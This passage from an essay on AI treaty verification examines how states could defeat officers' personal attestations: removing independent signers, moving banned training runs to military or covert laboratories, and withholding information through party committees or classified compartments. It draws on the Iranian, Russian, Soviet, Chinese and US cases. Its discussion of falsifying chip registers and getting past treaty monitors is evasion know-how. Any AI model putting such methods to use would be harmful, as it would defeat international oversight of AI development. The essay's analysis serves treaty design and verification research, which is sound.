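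The following August, RUSADA's founders, the Russian Olympic and Paralympic Committees, dismissed Ganus. The supervisory board had recommended this, citing financial irregularities that he denied. WADA said it was extremely concerned. The timing makes it hard to believe that his criticism played no part, but the founders gave an ordinary reason for dismissing a manager, and outsiders could not easily prove that it was a pretext.

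For three years WADA's conditions had achieved a good deal in getting a Russian official to confirm publicly what the foreign investigators had found. But his employers could still dismiss him. The version of the World Anti-Doping Code that took effect in January 2021 required national agencies to make operational decisions independently of government and sports bodies. That limits interference in a director's work, but it doesn't let an outside body appoint or dismiss him. Protecting him from dismissal would need a separate rule.

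Russia did face some consequences for its treatment of RUSADA. In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport halved the sanctions period to two years, but also made RUSADA's reinstatement depend on respect for the agency's independence. A year later RUSADA appointed Veronika Loginova, who had headed the sports ministry's anti-doping department, as director general. When the two years ended in December 2022, WADA did not reinstate RUSADA.

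Ganus's dismissal also came too late to hide the altered data, which WADA had found more than a year earlier. A state planning to break an AI treaty would do better to replace a director like him before the violation began, when he had nothing to reveal. Independence conditions therefore matter most when everything looks normal and foreign governments have little reason to pay attention.

### Whether loyalty costs competence

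Some political economists argue that autocrats give up competence to get loyalty. If so, signer substitution would make a prohibited project worse as well as riskier. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a dictator who appoints a vizier, or chief minister. An enemy may try to overthrow the dictator and offer the vizier a reward for helping. A more competent vizier can better judge whether the plot is likely to succeed.

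This makes the competent vizier dangerous. He can wait to change sides until the enemy is strong, which is when the dictator needs him. An incompetent vizier can't tell whether the enemy is strong, so betrayal is riskier for him. The dictator may therefore prefer a mediocre vizier, especially if his own position is weak. A secure ruler has less to fear from betrayal and can appoint more competent people.

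Alexei Zakharov reaches a similar result with a different argument in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016). In his model, less competent officials work harder to keep the dictator in power because they would probably lose everything if he fell, while competent officials could expect a new ruler to find a use for them. Scharpf and Gläßel's Argentine officers fit this account fairly well, since those with the worst academy records were the most likely to join the secret police.

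Later studies of government appointments give the idea mixed support. *The Costs of Patronage* (Guo Xu, 2018) found that governors in the British Empire with personal connections to the minister who appointed them got better-paid posts and raised less revenue. Both gaps disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) found that political connections led Brazilian public bodies to hire less competent people.

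In China, by contrast, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) found in *Political Selection in China* that good economic performance improved a provincial leader's chances of promotion more if he also had ties to someone at the top. They suggest that such ties make junior officials loyal, so senior ones can promote able people without fearing them. If that also holds for scientific appointments, China could fill its signing posts with people who are both loyal and good at their jobs. But provincial leaders are very different from AI researchers, and the loyalty explanation is an interpretation of the promotion data.

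The trade-off between loyalty and competence arises only if the job requires competence. A vizier who misjudges a plot can get the dictator overthrown, and a bad colonial governor collects less tax. But a person whose only task is to sign needs almost no competence. Newspapers, for example, lost nothing by naming sitting editors who had no talent for editing. If an AI treaty accepted a signature from a "compliance officer" with no other duties, the state could appoint the most loyal person it had without affecting the training run.

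Requiring the technical lead to sign changes this, because the state then has to find someone who is willing to lie and also able to run the project. How much it loses depends on how many people could do the job. Suppose n people are qualified and k of them would sign a false statement. If willingness has nothing to do with ability, the best of the willing candidates will on average have the rank

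(n + 1) / (k + 1).

If 20 people are qualified and six of them are willing, the state can expect to get its third-best candidate. Most projects could probably survive that. If only two are willing, it can expect to get about the seventh best, and if only one is willing, that person is as likely to come from the bottom half of the list as from the top half. The loss is greater if the ablest researchers are also the least willing, as Zakharov's model would predict when they have good prospects elsewhere. It is smaller if the state has already been promoting people who are both able and loyal, as in the Chinese study.

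The state can also try to avoid the trade-off by separating the title from the work. It appoints a loyalist as head of research to act as a straw signer, and lets his more capable deputy make the technical decisions. Sarbanes-Oxley helps prevent this by binding the principal officers or anyone who performs similar functions, whatever their titles. On Gerland's reading, the German press law had no such protection, because it treated the person who accepted the liability as the responsible editor.

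To apply a rule about functions, a verification authority would have to find out who really makes the technical decisions. It could ask the head of research to explain recent choices about training methods and computing, and compare his answers with the laboratory's records. This is a reasonable way to detect a figurehead, but an able loyalist would pass easily, and his knowledge of the real project would help him give a convincing false account.

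The requirement is therefore likely to hurt a violating state most when the prohibited run depends on one or two people who would be hard to replace and think breaking the treaty is wrong. A large state with many capable researchers may never be in that position. A smaller state may have only one person who could lead the work, and if she refuses to sign, the state must either persuade her or lose her.

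## Moving the work to a military or state-owned laboratory

A government whose head of research won't sign a false statement can leave her in her post and move the banned training run out of her laboratory. Suppose the defence ministry has its own computing institute. The ministry borrows 20 of her researchers, finds them enough chips and finishes the run there. On the next reporting date, she truthfully signs a statement that her laboratory is doing no prohibited work.

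Whether anyone at the institute has to sign depends on its status under the treaty. If the government has declared the institute to the verification authority, its director signs a personal attestation like the head of any other declared organisation. If the treaty exempts military laboratories, he doesn't have to sign. If the treaty covers the institute but the government hasn't declared it, the institute is a covert project, and the authority doesn't know to ask its director for an attestation.

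### Declared, exempt and covert laboratories

Attestation deals only with whether a person who knows the truth will lie about it. That question arises only at a declared state-run laboratory. The director there knows about the run, his statement is false, and the penalty applies to him. But the ministry appointed him, perhaps years before anybody proposed a treaty, so it may not need to replace him.

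He is also under more pressure than he would be at a company. If he is a serving officer, he may face a court martial for refusing. He has no outside directors or shareholders to complain to. His staff will usually have passed security vetting, which favours people who keep the state's secrets, and such people are probably also willing to commit a crime for the state often enough to matter. If the laboratory with 200 eligible employees in the earlier example were a vetted military one, the number willing to sign a false statement might well be closer to 180 than to 60, and drawing signers at random would then offer much less protection.

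A state that moves the work to an exempt laboratory doesn't need anyone to sign a false statement. The company's head of research tells the truth in the attestation, and the institute's director doesn't have to sign one. Prosecutors then have no false statement to charge, so a harsher penalty wouldn't help. The government hasn't technically broken the treaty either, because the ban its rivals agreed to leaves out the work they feared. They can fix that only by renegotiating what the ban covers.

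The treaty does ban a covert project's run, but the authority has to find the project before it can ask anyone about it. Attestations from declared laboratories might help a little, depending on their wording. The head of research who lost 20 people to the ministry can truthfully sign that her own laboratory is complying. If the form asked whether she knew of prohibited work anywhere in the country, she might have to lie or refuse. The ministry could easily avoid this by telling her that the 20 are working on weather forecasts, making her an uninformed signer.

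Baker and colleagues similarly divide verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second check requires accounting for what every known data centre is doing and looking for hidden ones. An attestation from a declared state-run laboratory is evidence about declared use and adds almost nothing to a search for hidden data centres. Neither check helps with an exempt laboratory, because the rules don't apply to it.

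### Whom the treaty binds

A treaty that regulates "companies that train AI models" exempts a laboratory run by a ministry, even if the treaty never mentions defence. A treaty can also exclude work done for a particular purpose, such as national defence, which may exempt private contractors too. An exclusion by purpose is hard to police when the technology has many uses. The same training run can produce a model that sorts intelligence reports and writes advertising copy, and the government can decide what the model was for after seeing what it can do.

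The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with the first problem by binding the state itself. Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders and jurisdiction from doing so. Article IV makes the same two promises for training runs above the ceiling. A run at a defence institute therefore counts as a run by the party, and the duty to report smaller runs before they start also covers the party's own work.

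The rules on chips don't depend on ownership either. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a facility that the party has declared and opened to monitoring. A defence institute that wants a larger cluster can declare it or hide it, but under these articles it can't claim to be exempt.

Article II of the draft treats any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation as an attempt to create superintelligence. The authority doesn't need to show what the model was for, so a defence minister can't avoid the rule by saying it was for planning supply routes.

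The head of the treaty's technical body may grant exceptions for runs above the ceiling if he or she considers the activity safe. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A defence ministry could apply under the same clause, but the technical body would oversee the run. The United States and China, as the initial members of the Executive Council, could each veto an exception, including one for the other's military.

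The same veto could protect a military laboratory from inspection. The Executive Council approves challenge inspections, and its "proactive" decisions require consensus. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, either country could block an inspection of its own defence institute. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council approve inspections by majority vote. A single government would find it harder to block an inspection under that rule, but the great powers may be less willing to accept the rule. The two-country draft relies instead on the United States and China to check each other independently, including through their intelligence agencies.

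### Iran's AMAD Plan

Iran had a declared nuclear programme and, for years, an undeclared military one. Its safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, requires it to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. Iran's counterpart to the IAEA was a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. Its president, Ali Akbar Salehi, signed for Iran in July 2015 when Iran and the IAEA agreed on a road map for settling old questions about possible weapons work.

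The weapons work had different managers. The IAEA (2011) described them in an annex based on its own investigations, Iran's answers and information from more than ten member states. In 1989 Iran founded the Physics Research Centre at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran. According to the member states, the centre managed an undeclared nuclear programme and was overseen, through a scientific committee, by an institute that coordinated research for the defence ministry. Iran said the centre's job was to prepare to respond to nuclear attacks and accidents and to give the ministry scientific advice.

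By the early 2000s the work had moved into the AMAD Plan, whose executive officer was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. His administrative staff were known as the Orchid Office. Of the plan's three technical groups, one looked for a way to produce uranium compounds for a secret enrichment programme, another studied high explosives and detonators, and the third redesigned the payload chamber of the Shahab 3 missile. The IAEA later saw documents that connected the uranium project to the missile project.

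In late 2003 senior officials ordered a halt, reportedly because they were worried about the security situation in Iraq and neighbouring countries. Staff stayed on to write up what they had achieved. Iran then cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of the work. It cleared the whole Lavisan-Shian site by early 2004 and said it was returning the land to the local municipality.

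Member states told the IAEA that some of the work later resumed, still under Fakhrizadeh. He first ran a new organisation of at least seven research centres that reported to the defence ministry. The centres officially did conventional military research, some of it with possible nuclear uses, and they drew on university laboratories and students. In 2008 he became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology, and by 2011 he was leading another defence research organisation next to the university. A state-run laboratory can therefore be hard to recognise, because some of the people working on its projects may be graduate students on an ordinary campus.

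The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisational structure suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive device. It was more cautious about the later years. Some activities took place after 2003, but not as part of a coordinated effort, and the IAEA had no credible indications of any after 2009. The work did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. Iran confirmed much of what the IAEA knew about the organisations involved, but denied that the AMAD Plan or the Orchid Office had existed as parts of a weapons programme.

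Civilian and military work were never completely separate. According to the 2011 annex, the company Kimia Maadan served as a cover for AMAD's chemical engineering and also helped the civilian organisation with procurement. Even in the declared programme, Iran built the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow secretly and declared them only after the IAEA had learned of them from other sources. A government can therefore hide a laboratory until foreigners find out about it and then declare it, at which point its managers could start signing attestations.

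### What the inspectors could reach

In November 2011 the IAEA reported that it could still verify that Iran was not diverting declared nuclear material from its declared facilities, but could give no credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. Sworn statements from the managers of the declared plants might have made the IAEA more confident about the declared material, but they would have done very little to settle whether Iran had undeclared material or activities.

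Military sites were much harder to inspect. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large cylinder at the Parchin military complex in 2000 and then put up a building around it. Other information indicated that the cylinder matched a chamber for containing test explosions, which a foreign weapons expert had described in his publications.

In February 2012 the IAEA asked to see the building. Satellite images from the following years showed that Iran shrouded it, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and part of the roof, demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

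The IAEA's Director General entered the building on 20 September 2015, three years and seven months after the request. He found no cylinder, but he saw an incomplete ventilation system and signs of recent refurbishment. Iran said the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives, but the IAEA's samples contained none of the compounds that long-term storage would have left behind. The agency concluded that Iran's activities at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there.

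Iran also used military secrecy to narrow what it would discuss. When the IAEA asked about computer models of how materials behave under explosive shock, Iran replied that such models had conventional military uses, which were none of the IAEA's concern, and later that it was not in a position to discuss them. Iran said it had developed a type of fast, precise detonator to improve safety after accidents with explosives. The IAEA found that the five accidents on Iran's first list didn't fit the dates of the detonator programme, but acknowledged that civilian and conventional military use of these detonators was growing. Iran had no exemption for conventional weapons research that resembled nuclear research, but for years it acted as if it did. The presumption in Article II of the AI draft would prevent a defence ministry from using this argument, at least for training runs above the limits.

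In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations (IAEA, 2025). A fourth, Lavisan-Shian, had already been extensively sanitised. According to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), the IAEA concluded in May 2025 that three locations, and possibly others, had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

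Accounts differ on which three locations the IAEA meant. UN News (2025) names Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, lists Lavisan-Shian instead of Turquzabad. It describes Turquzabad as a place where Iran kept material or equipment from the programme between 2009 and 2018. Iran blamed the contamination on sabotage or other malicious acts.

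The IAEA reached this conclusion more than 21 years after the halt order. If a state finished a banned training run at a covert laboratory, a finding that took this long would be of little use to its rivals.

### Who would have signed in Iran

If the IAEA had required personal attestations in 2002, when most of the AMAD work was under way, the managers of the declared plants would have signed for their own facilities. Some of those statements would have been false, because Iran was also concealing activities in the civilian programme. But a manager could have signed truthfully about his own plant regardless of what Fakhrizadeh was doing elsewhere.

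If Iran had declared the AMAD Plan as an organisation, Fakhrizadeh would have been the natural signer. He knew the work better than anybody and had real authority over it, so he would not have been a straw signer. But by the IAEA's account, he kept the leading role through three later moves between organisations. A ministry doesn't usually keep a man in charge of its most sensitive project for that long if it thinks he might refuse to cooperate. The threat of prison might still have worried him, but he would have been a very poor candidate for an independent signer.

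A form that asked the head of the civilian organisation about nuclear activity anywhere in Iran, to the best of his knowledge, would have put him at risk if he knew about AMAD. The shared procurement company suggests that at least a few people on the civilian side might have known something. But the defence ministry could have protected him by keeping him ignorant, and he would have had good reason not to ask. The wider question would have helped only if he had also had a duty to make enquiries and a right to enter places like Parchin, which the IAEA itself had trouble getting into.

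No attestation form would have reached Fakhrizadeh while the programme remained secret, so evidence of it had to come from other sources. Much of the detail about AMAD came from more than a thousand pages of documents that a member state gave to the IAEA, which learned of them only in 2005. In other countries, insiders have exposed military programmes, including that of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation.

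### What moving an AI project would take

Moving the work is much harder if the state has to move chips as well as people. For restricted research, moving people may be enough. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher cites an estimate that many algorithmic innovations have needed fewer chips than that. A defence institute could fit that many chips into one room without breaking the draft's rules on hardware, though the research itself would still be illegal.

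The draft's commentary says that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to perform 10^22 operations. That assumes they run close to their theoretical maximum speed. At half that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations, ten times the ceiling, would take about 2,500 H100s working for 13 weeks, and the chips would cost roughly $77 million. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time would take about 25,000 chips, costing about $770 million. Buildings, electricity and staff would add to the cost, but a large state could afford either project.

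Getting the chips to a covert site would be harder than paying for them. Under the draft, each party files a register of its large clusters every 90 days, with serial numbers where they exist. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, so a ministry can't explain a gap by saying the missing chips are under repair. A 13-week run would last just long enough to require at least one new register. The ministry would have to falsify that register, get false readings past the monitors, or use chips that the authority had never counted.

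Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium, because inspectors can count them and compare serial numbers, while uranium in chemical waste can't be measured exactly. In August 2011 IAEA inspectors measured the uranium metal and waste from old experiments at one Iranian laboratory and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg the operator had declared. In 2014 the IAEA decided that the difference was within measurement uncertainty. By 2025 it was again connecting uranium missing from that laboratory with the undeclared sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Counting chips and comparing serial numbers helps only with chips that were already on the register.

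A state could plausibly make the move quickly. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could gather chips into monitored facilities using eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. A government that had changed its mind about the treaty might try to use the same power to supply a defence laboratory, although the owners would know that their chips had been taken. The draft also allows large data centres to stay where they are under private ownership. A ministry could take over one of these without moving anything, but it would have to deceive the inspectors already there.

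Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, because their draft keeps existing chips, a country that decided to break it might be able to act quickly and leave others little time to respond. If governments instead destroyed the chips and dismantled the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on strong verification and the political will to enforce the terms.

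Iran's experience also gives some support to the argument that secrecy would slow the work. The IAEA judged that AMAD's process for producing uranium salts was technically flawed and of low quality compared with the one in Iran's declared programme. The IAEA doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a small secret team couldn't draw freely on the civilian engineers who knew how to do it better. Iran also bought equipment through companies that disguised the final user, and a foreign expert with a background in another country's weapons programme worked there for several years, officially to help produce tiny industrial diamonds.

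But Iran's experience probably overstates the delay for an AI project. AMAD's staff were trying to learn how to do things that nobody in Iran had done before. A ministry that takes 20 researchers from a leading laboratory gets people who have already trained large models, and it may get their code too. Iran also stopped for political reasons, so its modest results by 2003 don't show how far the programme could have gone.

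Moving work to a secret state laboratory would sacrifice less talent and revenue under a treaty than it does today, because the treaty would already have imposed much of the loss. Without a treaty, a government that moves a company's best people into a secret institute gives up the products they would have built. Once a treaty bans frontier training, the company can't legally build those products anyway. Some of its researchers will be underemployed, and a few may resent the ban enough to welcome a job offer from the ministry. The main loss would be the researchers who disagree with the project or have already moved abroad. A secret institute also can't publish its work or recruit openly, and it would have trouble selling a model that the state doesn't officially acknowledge.

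For a large state with experienced researchers, these obstacles would probably delay the move rather than prevent it. A state with only a handful of experts, or with no chips beyond those on the register, would find it much harder. In both cases, most of the treaty's protection would come from tracking chips and looking for hidden sites. A penalty for false signatures would do little to stop the move.

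### If governments ran AI development from the start

Some proposals would openly put governments in charge of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project as one alternative to their own plan, and cite proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and for a Multinational AGI Consortium. They reject this approach because they think no one, government or private, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

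Attestation would depend heavily on whether one government or several ran the project. If a single government took over all advanced development in its country, it would appoint every director and approve every signer. There would be no independent company for it to take the work from, and researchers who moved between its institutes would attract less attention. Every declared laboratory the authority relied on in that country would be state-run.

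Signers at a project shared by rival governments could be far more independent than anyone a national ministry could appoint. If each country nominated some of the signers and gave them full access, a government that wanted to misuse the project would need false signatures from people whose careers and families it didn't control. But the signers could vouch only for work they could see, and a member government could still run a covert project at home.

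## Party committees and state control inside a company

A government that wants a banned training run can leave a company's head of research and compliance officer in their posts, with their usual work, and have someone else make the decisions that matter. That might be a party committee, a security office or a director who represents the state on the board. The people who make those decisions sign nothing on the reporting date, because the treaty requires only the officers to sign.

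How much a party committee weakens a personal attestation depends on which powers it takes from the company's officers. An officer who has lost the power to decide may still know about a training run, and she can refuse to sign. If the committee controls promotions, it can gradually fill the signing posts with people who won't refuse. If it controls information, it can keep the officer from learning about the run, so that she signs without knowing about it. The state probably finds this last option the most attractive, because nobody has to lie to the verification authority.

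### How an order could bypass the compliance officer

In a hypothetical private company, a compliance officer signs the attestations, and the secretary of the party committee is also vice-president for strategy. A ministry official tells the secretary that the country needs a model ten times over the treaty's ceiling. The secretary passes this on to the head of computing, a party member, and warns him that it is a state secret. The head of computing already has the authority to share out chips between projects, so he reserves 2,500 H100s for 13 weeks and books them to "a government customer". The head of personnel, who also sits on the party committee, assigns 20 engineers to the same customer.

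The compliance officer reviews contracts, new budgets and papers for the board. But the ministry has signed no contract, the budget the board approved last year covers the chips and salaries, and nobody writes a paper for the board. If she notices the customer's account and asks about it, the security office tells her she doesn't have the clearance to know. She then signs a statement that, to her knowledge, the company is doing no prohibited work.

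A careful officer might refuse to sign at that point, because she has just learned that part of the company is closed to her. If she has her own access to the scheduling logs, the ministry will also struggle to hide 2,500 chips running for three months. It would have to hide them from the treaty's own monitors as well.

Something similar reportedly happened at Yahoo in 2015. Reuters reported in 2016 that the company had secretly written software to search all its customers' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials wanted. By this account, the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and the general counsel, Ron Bell, went directly to the email engineers and bypassed Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer. His team found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had broken in. Stamos resigned. Yahoo called the report misleading.

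If Stamos had signed a statement about Yahoo's systems before his team found the program, he would have signed in good faith. But Mayer and Bell knew about the program, so if a rule had also required their signatures, they would have had to lie to sign. In the imaginary company, the chief executive might not know either.

### What Chinese law allows

China matters most because it would have to join any serious AI treaty and its ruling party has its own organisations inside companies. Under Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023), in force since July 2024, a party organisation is to operate in a company in accordance with the party's constitution, and the company must provide the conditions for its activities. The article applies whoever owns the company, and it gives the party organisation no vote on the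 board and no veto.

Article 170 goes further for companies that the state owns outright or controls, giving the party organisation "a leading role". The organisation studies and discusses significant matters of operation and management, and it supports the company's own bodies in exercising their powers. If the state owns the whole company, a government agency also picks the chair and every director except the employees' representatives.

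Article 180 of the Company Law extends directors' duties of loyalty and diligence to a controlling shareholder or "actual controller" who runs the company's affairs in practice without being a director. Treaty drafters might want to borrow this provision, since it resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley rule about people who perform similar functions. But these duties are owed to the company, not to a foreign authority. A Chinese court also probably would not treat a party secretary as an actual controller just for passing on a ministry's instruction.

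#### Compliance officers in central enterprises

The rules on compliance officers come from the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), the agency that acts as owner of the large enterprises under China's central government. SASAC's *Measures for Compliance Management of Central Enterprises* (2022) contain several provisions that could help a treaty. They define compliance to include international treaties as well as Chinese law. Every major decision needs a compliance review, and the chief compliance officer must sign a clear opinion on that review. Each enterprise must also have a channel for reporting violations, keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, and prevent retaliation.

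The SASAC measures cover some forms of ignorance. An enterprise must hold staff to account for failing to find a violation they should have found, if the failure was deliberate or grossly negligent and harmed the enterprise. This is close to the lesser offence that Loening favoured for careless newspaper editors.

The compliance officer is not independent. The enterprise is not allowed to create a new senior post for the job, so the general counsel does it in addition to existing duties and reports to the enterprise's principal head. In a central enterprise, the head is usually both chairman and party secretary. The measures also list party leadership as their first principle and apply it to all compliance management. If a ministry wanted a banned run, the compliance officer's own boss could therefore be the person who delivered the order.

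The duty to sign also applies only if somebody presents the training run as a major decision. If the party secretary treats it as a detail of a computing plan that the board has already approved, nobody has to ask the compliance officer for an opinion. Even if asked, a general counsel may not know enough about training runs to notice what the paper leaves out.

Li and Guo's *Promulgation of Measures for Compliance Management of Central Enterprises* explains that SASAC drew on the practices of large international companies. General counsels outside China often report to the chief executive too, but a US company also has an audit committee and an outside auditor that the chief executive is not supposed to control. The Chinese measures don't bind private developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but they would apply to China Telecom, a central enterprise that trains its own large models.

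#### Special management shares

The Chinese state can also buy a small stake that carries unusual powers. Officials call this a special management share, and the press usually calls it a golden share. The holder gets a board seat and a say in decisions. *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses* (Almén and Carlsson, 2025) traces these shares to reforms launched in 2013, which were meant to let the state give up majority stakes in media companies without losing control. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023).

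The state has since used these shares in technology companies it never owned. In 2021 a government-owned company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese entity, and a party official, Wu Shugang, became one of the entity's three directors, with authority over content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. In January 2023 a state fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. The Irish Times reported that the aim was to tighten control over content at Alibaba's video site and web browser, and that it was unclear what rights the government would gain in many such deals.

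A director like Wu can ask managers questions and pass on what officials want, but he can't outvote two colleagues. One of Almén and Carlsson's interviewees thought a single seat would have no real effect on business decisions. The special rights could matter more than the vote, but outsiders often can't read the agreement that defines them.

#### The duty to help intelligence agencies

Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. China Justice Observer, a legal information site, dates the law's latest revision to April 2018.

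Article 7 covers only intelligence work, though people often cite it as proof that Beijing can order a company to do anything. Training a general-purpose model isn't obviously intelligence work, but a ministry could get round this by making an intelligence agency the customer. For attestations, the duty of secrecy matters more. Once a training run counts as intelligence work, an engineer who tells the compliance officer about it may be breaking the law, and so may a compliance officer who explains to a foreign inspector why she won't sign. This raises C, the cost of refusing, for people who might otherwise have refused.

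### What party organisations change in practice

Party control of state enterprises is well documented. Beck, in *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics*, draws on official documents and interviews with managers, officials and academics, and finds that the party has consolidated its dominance over decision procedures and appointments. Zeng, in *Corporate Governance in China*, likewise concludes that party organisations dominate major decisions in these enterprises. Treaty attestations signed only by the managers of such an enterprise would leave out the body that approves what they do.

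Private companies vary much more, and researchers don't agree on how many have a party organisation. Almén and Carlsson cite a party figure of 73.1% for 2017 and a business federation's figure of 48% for 2018. The figures may differ because of whether they count companies with no party members.

Company charters give some idea of the party's formal powers. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt checked whether 3,446 listed non-financial companies had added party provisions to their charters between 2015 and 2018. SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a Stanford research centre's summary of the study, reports that 12.8% of central state enterprises and 9.2% of local ones had not added the provisions, although they were required to. Nearly 6% of private companies added some voluntarily.

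Most of these private companies gave the party little power. Only 13.8% of them, or fewer than one in a hundred of all the private companies in the sample, required managers to consult the party committee before making decisions, and 4.8% provided for the chairman to be party secretary as well. Lin and Milhaupt interpret the amendments mainly as a signal of loyalty. By 2022 about half of listed private companies had written the party into their charters, but most used the standard wording of the Company Law, which gives the party no say in decisions.

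But a party secretary can have influence that doesn't come from the company's charter. At the internet company NetEase, for example, the party secretary was one of twelve vice-presidents in 2023, and the head of personnel usually sat on the party committee. People who hold both a company post and a party post could pass on an order as the imaginary company's managers did. The Center for a New American Security (2019), a US think tank, described foreign companies whose party representatives demanded a say in layoffs and promotions. By contrast, the Swedish companies that Almén and Carlsson interviewed said party activities had no effect on their business.

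Other researchers have studied whether party committees affect what companies do. Guo and colleagues (2024) found in a nationwide survey that private firms with party committees invested more in protecting the environment. Almén and Carlsson also describe a study by Zheng, Xie and Yuan, which used data from 2004 to 2015 and found that private companies manipulated their reported earnings significantly less if they had a party organisation, particularly if the chief executive was a party member. The researchers compare the party organisation to a nerve ending because it reports regularly to a higher party organisation.

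This finding is helpful for an AI treaty if a company cheats and the government wants to comply, because the party organisation could learn about a hidden run and report it to officials who would stop it. If the state directed the violation, the same people would pass its orders down. The study suggests that many party organisations do more than organise social activities, but it doesn't show that they would obey an illegal order.

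One reason for scepticism is that companies choose whether to cooperate with the party, and those that do may already differ from the rest. Colin Hawes, whose work Almén and Carlsson cite, argues that members of a party branch depend on the company for their income and so tend to put its interests first. Neil Thomas, then at the think tank MacroPolo, wrote in 2020 that the effect of party committees on corporate strategy was still unclear. The studies also measure averages across many companies, in areas where the party is open about what it wants, so they are weak evidence of how one AI laboratory would respond to a secret order.

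### What is known about Chinese AI developers

There is more evidence that the state has legal power over AI developers than that it has used that power. The state has a director at ByteDance, which makes the Doubao models, but that director's published powers concern content. At Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, the state's 2023 stake was in the unit that runs the company's video site and browser. Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* reports that a state internet fund invested in more than 40 technology companies, including the AI company SenseTime, and that most of these stakes don't appear to be golden shares.

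DeepSeek is a better example of officials influencing a technical decision. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is right, officials can affect how a private Chinese developer trains its models, although DeepSeek could change course when their preference proved impractical. Nothing in the report suggests that the request came through a party committee. Officials have also restricted some AI researchers' travel, which is another way to put pressure on developers.

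None of this is evidence that a party committee has secretly ordered a training run, but without a treaty, the state has had little reason to hide one. One of Almén and Carlsson's interviewees expected that a company's party organisation would probably grow suddenly if the company developed something the party considered critical. That is only a prediction, but it suggests that a company with a weak party committee today might not be free to refuse later.

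### Soviet First Departments

For decades, the Soviet Union had security offices, called First Departments, inside its research institutes and other workplaces that handled technical or scientific information or had printing equipment. They answered to the KGB rather than to the institute's director. Their staff kept secret documents, decided who could see them, and checked what scientists wanted to publish.

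A First Department's power came from deciding who knew what, so it didn't need to direct the research. A scientist could work on a material for years without learning which weapon it was for. If a foreign inspector had asked him to sign a statement that he knew of no weapons work, he could have signed honestly, and so could most of his colleagues. Scher's requirement of five signers from different divisions would have helped little if the First Department had kept all five divisions apart.

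The director, by contrast, usually had a high clearance and knew what his institute was for, so in signing an attestation he would have had to either lie about it or disclose it. But the state had chosen him. The people in such an institute who knew its purpose were loyal to the state, and many of the others didn't know its purpose, so an independent signer for a treaty would have been hard to find in either group.

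### Secret work in American companies

US law also lets a company do classified work that some of its own officers are not allowed to know about. Under the federal rules for contractors that handle classified information, the chair of the board, the senior manager and certain security officials need clearances. Other officers and directors can go without clearances if the board formally excludes them and records that they will have no access to the classified material. A chief financial officer could therefore certify accounts that include money from a programme she is not allowed to ask about. For the most sensitive programmes, even a chief executive with a clearance needs separate permission.

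The securities law that Sarbanes-Oxley builds on also has a national security exception. Companies must normally keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. But the head of a federal agency responsible for national security, acting on the president's authority, can issue a written directive that frees people who cooperate with the agency from liability under those two duties. Congress has therefore already allowed the executive to suspend some of the record-keeping that would help an officer find out what she is signing, although the exception doesn't excuse a knowingly false certificate.

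A US version of the imaginary company would not need a party committee. The Department of Defense could classify the run and give clearances to the head of computing and 20 engineers, but not to the compliance officer. If she asked about the customer, she would get the same answer.

The federal government has also started to take stakes in companies. In June 2025 it received a golden share in US Steel, which lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. In August it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. Neither company develops frontier AI models, and the main terms of both deals are public. The deals are precedents for taking a stake in an AI developer, but they are not evidence of secret control.

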